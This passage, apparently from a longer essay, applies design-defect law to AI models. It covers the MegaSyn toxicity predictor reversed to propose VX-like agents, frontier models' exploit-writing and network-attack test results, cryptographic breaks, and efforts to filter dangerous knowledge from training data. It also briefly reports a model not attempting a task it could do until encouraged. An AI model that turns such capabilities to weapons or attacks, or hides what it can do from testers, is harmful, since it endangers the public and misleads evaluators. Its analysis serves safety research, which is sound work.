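Cigarettes are a harder case than motorcycles, and courts in Massachusetts and New York reached opposite results on them. Marie Evans began smoking Newport cigarettes at 13 and died of lung cancer at 54. Her son sued the manufacturer, Lorillard, and proposed an alternative cigarette with no menthol, much less of the cancer-causing material in tar, and too little nicotine to cause addiction. Experts testified that patents for removing nicotine from tobacco went back to the 1920s and that companies had for years sold cigarettes with very little nicotine. Lorillard replied that dangerous levels of tar and addictive levels of nicotine were inherent in all ordinary cigarettes, so the alternative was a fundamentally different product.

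The Massachusetts court agreed that the alternative had to be a cigarette and that a jury could not condemn all cigarettes, but it did not agree that every cigarette must be addictive. It reasoned that addicted smokers would not accept a cigarette without the nicotine they craved, but that a person deciding whether to start, usually a teenager wanting to fit in with friends, might find it a reasonable alternative. If only addicted smokers counted, a manufacturer would gain more legal protection by making its product more addictive. The court refused to allow this and upheld the finding that the design was defective.

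*Adamo* concerned a claim that two companies should have sold Norma Rose, who smoked for more than 40 years, cigarettes with less tar and nicotine. The trial judge defined a cigarette's function loosely, as being "lit, burned and inhaled". The New York Appellate Division rejected that definition in *Rose v Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp*, an earlier stage of the same case, remarking that under it a person "could smoke lettuce". In *Adamo*, the New York Court of Appeals held that a cigarette's only function is to give the smoker pleasure. The plaintiffs lost because they had not tried to prove that smokers found light cigarettes as satisfying as regular ones.

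The cigarettes and their hazards were much the same in both states. If a cigarette's use is to satisfy an established smoker, S is close to zero, and if its use is to give a teenager something to smoke with friends, S may be close to 1. The Massachusetts approach seems better suited to addiction, because the hazard partly creates an addict's demand. But the New York court was reasonably concerned that a very loose description of a product's function makes almost any hazard look separable. If a cigarette only has to be something that burns, for example, lettuce would serve the same function.

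A manufacturer can make the opposite mistake and describe its product so narrowly that no alternative could qualify. A Manhattan restaurant worker lost the sight in one eye when a drain cleaner made of 100 percent lye splashed out of a drain. The cleaner's makers argued that any change in its composition would make it a different product. The New York Court of Appeals held in *Yun Tung Chow v Reckitt & Colman, Inc* (2011) that this argument was not enough to have the case dismissed. The makers still had to show that pure lye was reasonably safe to sell to ordinary people for clearing drains.

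Judge Robert Smith agreed with the result but saw a weakness in the worker's case. The worker's expert had proposed a solution containing only 3 to 5 percent lye and admitted that it would take "somewhat longer" to clear a drain, but never said how much longer. Most people would probably accept an extra ten minutes to protect their eyes, but a restaurant could not use a product that took two days.

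A plaintiff with no safer design to propose sometimes argues that the whole category of product does more harm than good. Toke (1996), in *Categorical Liability for Manifestly Unreasonable Designs*, discusses such claims about handguns, cigarettes and above-ground swimming pools. American courts had accepted them only three times, and legislatures had overridden the decision each time. Toke argued that courts are the wrong place to decide whether society should have a product at all, and in *Adamo* the New York Court of Appeals likewise left any ban on regular cigarettes to legislatures. So when a hazard is inseparable from a product's usefulness, a design-defect suit will usually fail, however large the hazard is. Manufacturers may still have to warn people, and lawmakers may ban the product or restrict who can buy it.

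### A toxicity predictor turned around

An AI system for discovering drugs shows how hard it can be to decide which relation holds. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in North Carolina, used software called MegaSyn to propose new molecules that might work as medicines. Part of the system predicted each molecule's toxicity. According to Fabio Urbina, a scientist at the company quoted in Chemistry World, the software normally gave likely toxic molecules a low score, steering the search toward safer ones.

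In 2020 the organisers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons asked the company to talk about how someone could misuse such software. Urbina, chief executive Sean Ekins and their colleagues reversed the scoring so that the program favoured toxic molecules, and published an account in 2022. Scientific American reports in *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* that the program produced 40,000 molecules in less than six hours, including the nerve agent VX, other known chemical weapons and many new molecules that the software predicted would be more toxic than VX. Urbina said the work "wasn't any different from something we had done before".

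The team made none of the molecules. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review of drug design for cancer, points out that the demonstration showed how easily someone could redirect the software, but not that the new molecules were so poisonous. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, told Scientific American that what seems possible in theory has often proved impossible in practice. Elana Fertig of Johns Hopkins University thought that such software could still speed up the making of lethal weapons. They disagree about the size of the risk, which does not affect whether the hazard can be separated from the use.

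The toxicity predictor is both useful and hazardous because it identifies poisonous molecules. If it ranks a thousand molecules from safest to most toxic, a chemist can use the list to avoid poisons, and a poisoner can use the same list to choose one. Making the predictor less accurate would hinder the poisoner, but it would also cause the chemist to miss more harmful molecules.

The predictor may give more detail than the chemist needs, just as a household's water may be hotter than it needs to be. To reject a molecule, the chemist only needs to know that it is too toxic for a medicine. A ranking of the molecules far beyond that limit is of little use to the chemist, but it might be very useful to a poisoner. A predictor that gave all those molecules the same result could be nearly as useful for making medicines and less useful for making weapons. However, it would still identify poisons,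 and someone with a copy of the software might be able to restore the missing detail.

The molecules themselves overlap in a similar way, since VX acts on the same enzyme as some Alzheimer's drugs. The company had earlier used MegaSyn to look for such drugs. A company that studies Alzheimer's would lose a good deal if its software could not work on that enzyme, while a company that works only on unrelated diseases might lose nothing. The separable share would therefore differ between them even if they used the same program.

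The freedom to reverse the scoring is easier to separate from the software's usefulness, because outside chemists looking for medicines do not need software that rewards toxicity. Ekins suggested offering such software only through an online interface that returns molecules of low predicted toxicity, with limits on who can use it and how many molecules they can generate. For those chemists, this change in access would remove much of the hazard with little loss of usefulness.

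An online interface limits misuse better for a service that invents molecules than for one that checks them. The first can withhold toxic molecules, but the second has to tell chemists when the molecules they submit are dangerous, and a poisoner could submit a molecule and get the same answer. The interface also leaves the predictor unchanged, so the company, or anyone who obtains a copy of the software, can still run the search toward or away from toxicity on their own computers.

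## The argument that a general-purpose model's capability is its hazard

A company that sells software for discovering drugs knows roughly what its customers want, so it can look for features they would not miss. The developer of a general-purpose AI model sells one model to chemists, programmers, teachers and hospitals, and cannot list in advance everything they will do with it. This difference is the starting point of an argument that the dangerous capability of such a model is a product hazard, like the flammability of gasoline. The argument has three premises:

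1. Developers of general-purpose models sell general skill, which customers apply to tasks of their own choosing.
2. Harmful tasks draw on the same skills as beneficial tasks.
3. Those skills arise from general training, so they appear even when nobody teaches them.

The conclusion is that a developer cannot remove the hazard without removing the product.

The argument needs all three premises. Without the first, a developer could sell only the harmless skills. Without the second, honest customers would never use the dangerous skills. Without the third, a developer could avoid the hazard by not teaching the model the dangerous skills.

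The second premise also has to hold for every skill a harmful task needs. Suppose an attack takes ten skills and honest customers want nine of them. A developer that could leave out the tenth would stop the attack and lose no customers, so the separable share would be high even though the attack and the honest work overlap almost completely. If customers want all ten, the developer can stop the attack only by making the model worse at something they pay for.

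The argument concerns only capability, so even if it is right, a developer can still limit who may use the model or train it to refuse harmful requests.

### Security skills that nobody set out to teach

Much of the evidence comes from computer security. A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working attack that uses the flaw. In March 2026 Anthropic described its model Claude Opus 4.6 as far better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. A month later it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was good at finding, fixing and exploiting them.

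Carlini and colleagues compared the two models on flaws in the Firefox web browser that Mozilla had already fixed in the next version. Opus 4.6 turned the flaws into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. The researchers also ran both models on about a thousand open-source projects and graded the worst crash each model could cause on a scale from 1 to 5. Opus 4.6 caused one crash at level 3 and none above it. Mythos Preview reached level 5, which means complete control over what the program does next, on ten fully patched targets.

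Anthropic has a commercial interest in presenting its models as powerful, but the British government's AI Security Institute also found a clear improvement. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded on 73 percent of expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also tested it on a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to capture and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all the steps, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the institute could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended company.

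These tests measure how capable the model is but cannot show where the capability came from. For that we have only Anthropic's account that it did not explicitly train the model in these skills. Carlini and colleagues add that the model could not have memorised flaws that nobody had found before, so it must have some general skill at finding them. But public writing about programming includes a great deal about security, and a model trained on it may learn to attack software without anyone at the company intending it. If Mythos Preview learned this way, premise 3 is true of how developers train models now, but a developer might still avoid the hazard by choosing different training material.

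For premise 2, Carlini and colleagues compare the model to fuzzers, programs that feed huge amounts of random data into other software to see what makes it crash. When fuzzers first came into wide use, people worried that they would help attackers find flaws faster. They did, but fuzzers are now a standard tool for defenders. The researchers expect powerful AI models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, though perhaps not at first. Their prediction is about which side will gain more from a skill that both would use.

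### Vaccines, venom and viral shells

Developing a medicine can require working with the thing that makes people ill. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two examples. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated the components of a snake venom that make a person's blood pressure crash. A model that could not help with the pathogen or the venom would be of little use for these parts of the work.

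However, the examples cover only some of the steps. A vaccine maker and a weapon maker both have to grow the pathogen, but the weapon maker also has to spread it. The examples therefore show that the two kinds of work share some skills, but not that they share all of them.

The overlap also varies within biology. Anthropic at first had Claude Fable 5, a model it sells to the general public, hand almost all biology questions to a less capable model. In August 2026 it let Fable 5 answer far more questions about symptoms, lab results and biology lessons, but kept diverting those about virology, toxicology and molecular design. Anthropic evidently thought it could tell a patient's questions from a weapon maker's, but could not yet do so for a professional virologist's.

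A test from gene therapy bears on premise 3. Gene therapies can use adeno-associated viruses to deliver genes, and scientists modify these viruses in ways that can affect how well the outer shell assembles. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Claude Mythos 5, in June 2026, it reported a test in which AI models had to predict this effect. The modified viruses came from Dyno Therapeutics, and nobody had published the results, so the models could not have read the answers. Anthropic had not explicitly trained its models for the task, but its most capable ones outperformed specialised protein models.

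Anthropic worries that the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus, but the company also says that shell assembly is the simplest viral trait to predict in this setting. The test is good evidence that a useful biological skill can appear without anyone teaching it, but it gives little idea of how much that skill would help someone do harm.

### Breaking codes in order to trust them

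In cryptography, the harmful task and the beneficial one can be the same. Cryptographers test a new scheme by trying to break it, and they trust it only after many attempts have failed.

HAWK was a digital signature scheme, a method for proving that a message comes from its supposed sender. Its designers wanted it to withstand quantum computers, which could one day break most signature schemes now in use. It had survived two rounds of expert review over two years in a competition run by the US standards agency NIST. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview then found a much better attack in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. The model worked mostly on its own, supervised by a researcher who had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in the branch of mathematics behind HAWK.

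Earlier researchers had proved that a certain kind of hidden symmetry in HAWK's mathematics would permit an attack if someone could find it efficiently, and Mythos Preview found one. For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected work to recover a secret key fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, about 67 million times fewer. The larger versions remained impractical to attack, but users would have needed keys twice as long to get the security they had expected. The designers withdrew the scheme, and NIST lists it as withdrawn.

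Léo Ducas, one of the designers, is quoted in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) as saying that a secure version of the scheme was still possible but would be too inefficient to compete. He added that three or four earlier attacks by other researchers had come very close, and that a human reached similar results later the same week. The model was therefore doing what mathematicians in the field already do. Anthropic connects the result to a general ability to do mathematical research, and points out that language models had recently settled several open problems. Because the attack was itself mathematical research, a developer could hardly remove a model's ability to find such attacks without also removing its ability to do that research.

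A second result from the same project shows that a developer may not know what capabilities it is selling. Another researcher asked the model to improve on known attacks against a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. At first the model treated any improvement as impossible and did not attempt the problem. After a few messages of encouragement, it worked for days and produced an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best, though still far too slow to use. The model had the capability from the start but initially had no tendency to use it, so a tester who stopped after the first attempt would have recorded that it could not do the task.

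Nobody was using HAWK, so breaking it harmed no one. The same kind of discovery is more dangerous when people already depend on the scheme. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and said they posed no immediate threat to the public. Both plan to move their own systems to newer schemes without these weaknesses by mid-2027.

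Two companies made such discoveries separately, which gives some support to premise 3 because it suggests that the skill does not depend on one company's methods. The support is limited because the companies did not say whether they had trained the models for cryptography.

The companies withheld their methods but could still publish the warning, because people who run websites need to know that they should change to a newer scheme and do not need a working attack. The companies could not separate the warning from the method inside the model, because a model has to be able to find a weakness before anyone can warn the public about it.

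The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted on Simon Willison's Weblog (2026) after the HAWK result, thought there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking codes. The world is now replacing its old cryptographic schemes, and a flaw in a new one does much less damage if it is found before everyone has adopted it. His one reservation was that AI might undermine all the hard mathematical problems that such schemes rely on.

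### How closely skills rise together

A few striking cases cannot show how general the pattern is. Researchers can look for it more widely by checking whether models that do well on one kind of test also do well on others.

*Benchmark correlations*, by the research group Epoch AI, compares how 17 tests rank AI models. It uses rank correlation, which is 1 if two tests put the models in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.79 between tests from the same field, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 between tests from different fields. A model's rank on a mathematics test is thus nearly as good a guide to its rank on a coding test as to its rank on another mathematics test.

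*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) compared 96 versions of leading models on twelve tests and found that a single underlying score could account for 79 percent of the variation in their results. If the twelve tests had nothing in common, the figure would be about one twelfth, or 8 percent. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a similar figure, 75 percent, for 156 models on ten tests.

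Part of this agreement comes from models improving over time. A model from 2026 beats one from 2023 at almost everything, so any two tests that include both will tend to agree. Zhu found that release date explained about half of the variation in the main factor behind the scores. After Zhu adjusted for date, this factor's share of the variation the tests have in common fell from about 75 percent to about 60 percent, so most of the pattern remained.

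The tests in these studies measure ordinary work and knowledge. *Safetywashing* (2024) also covers dangerous knowledge, using a test of facts that could help someone make weapons or attack computers. Models' scores on that test correlated with their general capability at about 0.88 for biology, 0.81 for chemistry and 0.86 for computer security. Resistance to jailbreaks did not rise with general capability, so these correlations don't just reflect better models doing better on every test. The models in that study are now old, and knowing dangerous facts is easier than carrying out a dangerous project.

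Scores in different areas do not always rise together. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.04 between a coding test and a test of difficult general knowledge, although few models had taken both. In *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026), most of 56 subjects followed one general trait closely, but college mathematics followed it much less closely.

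Even a perfect correlation between useful and dangerous skills would not prove that a developer must accept both. Large supermarkets stock more bread and more bleach than small ones, but any of them could stop selling bleach and sell as much bread as before. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible explanations for correlated skills in AI, which would produce much the same benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who raises it makes the model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers work on each of them because customers want models that can do many things.

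Premise 3 requires something like the deep world, because in a contingent world a developer could save money by not working on the dangerous abilities. Epoch AI saw a little evidence for the contingent view in the Claude models of the time, which were unusually good at computer tasks and less good at advanced mathematics, apparently because Anthropic had concentrated on computer tasks. Mythos Preview's security skills, which it was not taught, are evidence for the deep view. The two findings are compatible if skills spread easily between neighbouring fields, such as programming and computer security, and less easily between distant ones. In that case, the hardest hazards to avoid would be those that come from abilities close to the ones customers most want.

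### Narrow systems as an alternative

Premise 1 describes a business decision, and developers could decide differently. AlphaGo, for example, played the board game Go better than any human but could do nothing else, so no one could have used it to write an exploit.

Eric Drexler, an engineer and writer on future technology, developed this idea in 2019 under the name "comprehensive AI services". People would get the benefits of advanced AI from many separate services, each built for a limited task, without needing a single general agent. In 2025 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI", which would explain the world and estimate how likely things are but would have no goals of its own and take no actions.

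The usual reply is that such systems would lose in the market. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by Gwern Branwen that predates both proposals, argues that AIs limited to giving people information will be less intelligent, less efficient and less valuable than AIs that act for themselves. An agent can try something, see what happens and learn from it, whereas a tool has to wait for a person at every step. Current models partly support this argument. They acquire most of their knowledge in pretraining, where they take no actions, but Anthropic credits Mythos Preview's security skills partly to greater autonomy.

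*Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, a comment on an online forum, argues that whoever can build a well-behaved general AI could probably use the same methods to build a badly behaved one, whether or not the parts were tools. Drexler did not deny such dangers, and in a passage quoted in the comment, he takes it for granted that concerns about agents are important.

These proposals tend to combine two changes that have different effects. Removing an AI's ability to act reduces the danger of what it might do by itself, but it does much less to reduce misuse, because a system that only answers questions can still answer a poisoner's questions. Narrowing what the AI knows does reduce misuse, but only if the narrow field is itself harmless. The drug-discovery software that proposed nerve agents was narrow, and so are fuzzers. A service that only looked for software flaws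 would still pose the hazard that worries security experts most.

Narrow systems may also be worse at the tasks they were built for. In the viral-shell test, Anthropic's general models outperformed the specialised ones. This was only one test of one trait, and a specialised model with more data might do better, but the result suggests that a gene-therapy company would lose some performance by avoiding general models.

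Premise 1 is therefore true of what the leading developers sell, but often false of what a particular customer, such as a hospital, needs. If many customers chose narrower models, fewer people would have access to a dangerous capability. The hazard would remain wherever someone wanted a general model, or a narrow one for a dangerous field.

### Harm that depends on context

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a model cannot be safe or dangerous in itself. In their 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*, they compare trying to make a model that nobody can misuse to trying to make a computer that nobody can use for bad things. A bank's email asking customers to log in and a thief's imitation of it may differ only in where the link leads, so a model that writes the text has no way to distinguish them.

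This supports premise 2, although people usually take it as a criticism of those who worry about dangerous models. If the bank and the thief can use the same paragraph, no change to the model can stop the thief without also affecting the bank. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with the argument's use of the word "hazard" because they place the danger in how people use the model. But chemical engineers call gasoline's flammability a hazard even when there is no spark nearby.

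Some safety engineers define a hazard differently, which changes the conclusion. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) follows the engineer Nancy Leveson in defining a hazard as a state of the whole system that will lead to an accident if outside conditions are bad enough. The definition covers only states that the system should never be in, and Dobbe recommends drawing the system's boundary so that designers have some control over those states. By this definition, a room full of gasoline vapour is a hazard, but the flammability of gasoline is not. A builder can prevent the hazard by ventilating the room, without changing the gasoline.

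Dobbe's example from AI is software that predicts where crimes will happen. Developers can adjust it until it meets a mathematical standard of fairness. But if the police use it to make more arrests in districts they already patrol heavily, the results are still discriminatory, and data from those arrests may be used to train the next version. Examining the program alone could not reveal this problem, so Dobbe wants designers to include the police and the source of the data in their analysis.

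Under Leveson's definition, the hazard is a situation, such as a criminal using a general-purpose model with nobody watching, rather than the model's skill at attacking software. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can try to prevent that situation and still sell the whole capability, so it is no longer true that removing the hazard means removing the product. This is partly a change of vocabulary, since the capability is still inseparable from the product, but it directs attention to things a developer can change. It is less useful to a developer that has published its model's weights and no longer controls who runs them.

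*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a May 2024 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts many of their points but rejects the general rule. It argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system, and that people have to decide case by case. That seems right, because context matters more for some tasks than for others. Almost everyone who wants a persuasive email has an innocent reason, so only the context can reveal the exceptions, whereas very few people have an innocent reason to want a pathogen that spreads more easily. If a developer could remove a model's ability to help make such a pathogen without damaging its other knowledge of biology, this would inconvenience some virologists and hardly anyone else.

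### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Finding a flaw in software and exploiting it are different skills, which complicates the case of Mythos Preview. Someone who finds a flaw may not know how to turn it into an attack. A defender can repair the flaw once it is found, but an attacker still has to write the exploit. Exploit writing therefore looks like the tenth skill, the one that attackers need and honest customers could do without.

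Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examines the two skills separately. For exploits, it combines about fifteen security tests into one score and tracks that score over time. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Across 21 large organisations, recorded serious vulnerabilities were 142 percent above their 2025 level in April 2026 and 262 percent above it in May, the first months in which selected organisations could use Mythos Preview. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use, so people were searching much harder than before, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws. The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily checked program for transferring data,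 already had several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model was very good at finding flaws but that its predecessors were too.

So one skill improved greatly from one model to the next, while the other may have improved only a little. This counts against a simple version of premise 3, in which all skills improve at the same rate. It also means a model could be a strong defender and a weak attacker, at least for a time, as Opus 4.6 was.

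Defenders would still lose something if the model could not write exploits. According to Epoch AI, this skill helps Mythos Preview check whether a suspected flaw is real and judge how serious it is, so people waste less time on false alarms. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks found that the model could combine several minor flaws into a serious attack, which showed them which minor flaws to repair first. This matters to an organisation with thousands of reports and few people to read them. Without exploits, it could still find most of the flaws but would mainly lose staff time, and some organisations might accept that loss in return for fewer capable attackers.

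If Mythos Preview is the original design and the hazard is measured by the number of working Firefox exploits, using Opus 4.6 instead cuts that number from 181 to 2, removing about 99 percent of the hazard. A customer who only wants to find flaws might tolerate the loss of usefulness, in which case the separable share S would be at least about 0.99. But for a customer who wants the best available programmer, Opus 4.6 is weaker in many other ways, and the loss could easily exceed any reasonable value of e.

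Both customers would prefer a model with the coding ability of Mythos Preview and the exploit-writing ability of Opus 4.6, but general progress did not produce one. Anthropic described a gap between its models' ability to find vulnerabilities and their ability to exploit them. When it announced its next major model a month later, that gap had largely closed. To keep it open, a developer would have to hold back exploit-writing while related skills continued to improve.

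## Attempts to build models without a dangerous capability

Anthropic has tried to limit the security skills of three of its models. It tried to reduce them selectively in Claude Opus 4.7, and it left security tasks out of training for Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5. Other researchers have built small models that know little about biology or medicine, mostly by keeping the relevant text out of their training data. If a dangerous capability is the product itself, such attempts should either fail or make the model much less useful.

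### Claude Opus without security training

Opus 4.7 is the hardest of the three to learn from, because measuring what Anthropic's effort achieved would require training a second Opus 4.7 without that effort and comparing the two.

Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 are easier to judge because Anthropic tested both alongside Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, the newer Opus improved greatly at security tasks simply because it became more capable in general. The scores below come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, and Anthropic switched off the models' safeguards for these tests.

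| Test | Measure | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz | Targets where the model caused at least a crash | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz | Targets where it took full control | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox 147 | Working exploits in 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 |
| ExploitBench | Complete exploits against Chrome's JavaScript engine | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| CyScenarioBench | Success rate on nine multi-stage attacks | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

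In the OSS-Fuzz test, a model receives a fully patched open-source program and has to find a flaw without hints, then take the attack as far as it can. Opus 5 caused crashes about as often as Mythos 5 but took full control less than a third as often. Anthropic concludes that Opus 5 is nearly as good at finding flaws but much worse at exploiting them.

The company draws the same conclusion from the Firefox test, where Opus 5 made at least partial progress in 87 percent of its attempts and Mythos 5 in 90 percent. But that test gives the models crashes that an earlier model had already found. It measures how well a model can pick a promising crash and build on it, so it is weak evidence of how well a model finds flaws. The evidence that the two models are equally good at finding flaws comes mainly from OSS-Fuzz.

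To estimate the separable share, S, we can treat Mythos 5 as the original design and Opus 5 as the alternative. A customer who only wants to find flaws loses less than 1 percent by switching, as measured by OSS-Fuzz crashes. The hazard falls by 69 percent if we count programs fully taken over, 41 percent for Firefox exploits, and 25 percent for exploits against Chrome's engine. For this customer, S is therefore at least a quarter to two thirds, depending on the measure, though the highest figure is based on only 17 successes.

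The British AI Security Institute tested early versions of Opus 5 on three simulated networks and judged it about as capable as Mythos 5, according to findings reproduced in the system card. Opus 5 took over one company network in 8 of 10 attempts. On a similar network with some basic defences, its best attempt reached step 22 of 23, further than any earlier model, but it completed fewer steps on average than Mythos 5. The institute builds its networks around common weaknesses such as outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords, so an attacker may not need to write a difficult new exploit. If Opus 5 is held back at all, that protects people who use a well-maintained browser more than it protects small companies with poor security.

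### What else could explain the gap

Opus 5's lack of security training can explain the gap between it and Mythos 5 only if Mythos 5 had such training. Anthropic said it had not explicitly trained the earlier Mythos Preview to attack software. If the same is true of Mythos 5, neither model had the training, and something else must explain the difference.

Mythos 5 may simply be the stronger model. Anthropic sells Opus 5 at half the price of Fable 5, the public counterpart of Mythos 5, and describes Opus 5 as close to Fable 5 in intelligence. A small difference in general skill can become a large one in exploit-writing, because an exploit fails if any step fails. If an exploit takes ten steps, a model that gets each step right 95 percent of the time will finish about 60 percent of its exploits, while a model that manages 85 percent will finish about 20 percent. Opus 5 also trails Mythos 5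 in biology research, and leaving out security tasks would not explain that gap.

Although Opus 5 trails on some tests, Anthropic reports that it beat every other model on a test of difficult software engineering and scored three times as high as the next-best model on a test of unfamiliar puzzles. A model that was only slightly weaker across the board would not be expected to get those results. Some selective effect is therefore plausible, but the published scores aren't enough to establish its size or cause.

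The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 is cleaner because Anthropic left security tasks out of the training of both. Opus 4.8 produced 22 working Firefox exploits and Opus 5 produced 131. Leaving out the tasks may have slowed the growth of the skill, but it did not stop it. This is good evidence that dangerous skills arise from general training.

It is weaker evidence that nobody could prevent them, because Anthropic does not say that it removed writing about security from Opus 5's training data. The model may have learned from that writing, as Mythos Preview may have. To find out what happens without such text, researchers have to change the training data.

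### Filtering documents

In data filtering, a developer leaves selected text out of the training data so that the model does not learn from it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried this with biological knowledge related to weapons. They worked as follows:

1. They took 24,453 documents on sensitive biology and had an AI model extract a list of telltale terms.
2. They searched all the training data for those terms. About 92 percent of the documents in the main training set contained too few of them to matter and stayed in.
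3. A small AI model, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, read the suspicious documents and decided which to drop.
4. They made up the lost text with harmless documents or by repeating some of the rest, so that the filtered models trained on as much text as an unfiltered one.
5. They trained the models from scratch and compared them.

Each model had 6.9 billion weights. Sorting the documents with a small AI model took less than 1 percent as much computing power as training. The strictest version of the filter skipped step 3 and dropped every suspicious document, about one in twelve.

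O'Brien and colleagues measured the result with the biology questions from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a multiple-choice test that Li and colleagues published in 2024. The questions are harmless but cover subjects close to weapons-making, so researchers can estimate a model's dangerous knowledge without publishing any. On the original biology questions, a model that always chose the longest of the four answers would score 46 percent, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also wrote a harder version in which a model had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives.

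On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. The team saw no loss in unrelated abilities such as common sense and reading comprehension. By these measures, the hazard could be separated almost entirely from the models' other abilities.

However, the team's tests of useful knowledge covered high-school and college biology but left out virology and medical genetics, because those subjects overlap so much with the dangerous material. Leaving them out was reasonable when checking for accidental damage, but it means a virologist could find a filtered model nearly useless without the tests detecting any loss. For customers who never ask about viruses, a high share of the useful knowledge can be separated from the dangerous knowledge, but nobody measured that share for customers who do.

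O'Brien and colleagues also tried training a model on biology documents that another AI had rewritten to be wrong. This often increased the model's score on the sensitive questions. They suspect that even false biology made the model familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

Anthropic got a smaller effect in the same month. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and trained a model on the rest. Accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Guessing scores 25 percent, so the part of the score that reflects knowledge fell by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. Scores for prose, code and general knowledge did not drop significantly.

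A third is much less than O'Brien and colleagues achieved, perhaps because O'Brien's team chose to remove too much rather than too little. The two teams also used different tests. Chen and colleagues found that choosing a filter is hard, too. They built six, and the one that best sorted AI-written examples of harmful and harmless documents did badly on real ones. When they used it as a second check, the filtered model ended up with slightly more weapons knowledge than the unfiltered one.

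OpenAI says it filtered harmful content, especially hazardous biological knowledge, from the training data of a model whose weights it published, according to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). Stella Biderman, one of the scientists behind *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that the big companies could easily do such work but are "incredibly secretive" about their training data. Most of the detailed public evidence therefore comes from models far smaller than the ones people use.

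### Filtering words

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model reads, instead of whole documents. If an article about a hydroponic farm mentions salmonella once, a document filter has to keep the mention or discard the article, while a token filter can act on the mention alone. In one version of the method, the model could still see a flagged token but did not learn to predict it. In another, a blank replaced it.

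Researchers who lacked the resources to train models large enough to be dangerous used medical knowledge as a stand-in for a dangerous capability and tried to remove it while keeping knowledge of biology. Their largest model had 1.8 billion weights. After token filtering, it was as bad at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Filtering whole documents had the same effect as cutting the computing power to about one thirtieth.

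The filtered model scored close to chance on questions from two medical exams. It did slightly worse in biology and not noticeably worse in other subjects. Its answers to patients' questions were often nonsense, such as one that began, "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria".

Rathi and Radford filtered a model's training data by replacing medical tokens with blanks. After the same training in refusal, the filtered model refused medical questions twice as often as an unfiltered one, without refusing many more ordinary requests. This contradicts the concern that a model ignorant of a subject may not know when to refuse a question about it. They suggest that the filtered model only had to tell unfamiliar text from familiar text, which is easy. It was poor at telling one branch of medicine from another, so a developer would have had trouble getting it to discuss neurology but refuse questions about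 infectious disease.

Filtering worked better on larger models than on smaller ones, over a range from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. That is encouraging, but the largest of these models is small by current standards. When Rathi and Radford deliberately mislabelled even a few more tokens, the filter became much less effective, though removing a wider range of text made up for some of the errors.

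A medical filter identifies text about medicine, which may not be the same as text that makes a model good at medicine. A statistics textbook, for example, might teach a model to interpret a drug trial without using any medical terms. Rathi and Radford say that an ideal filter would remove whatever contributes to the dangerous capability, and that theirs only approximates this by removing related knowledge.

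### Confining knowledge to a removable part

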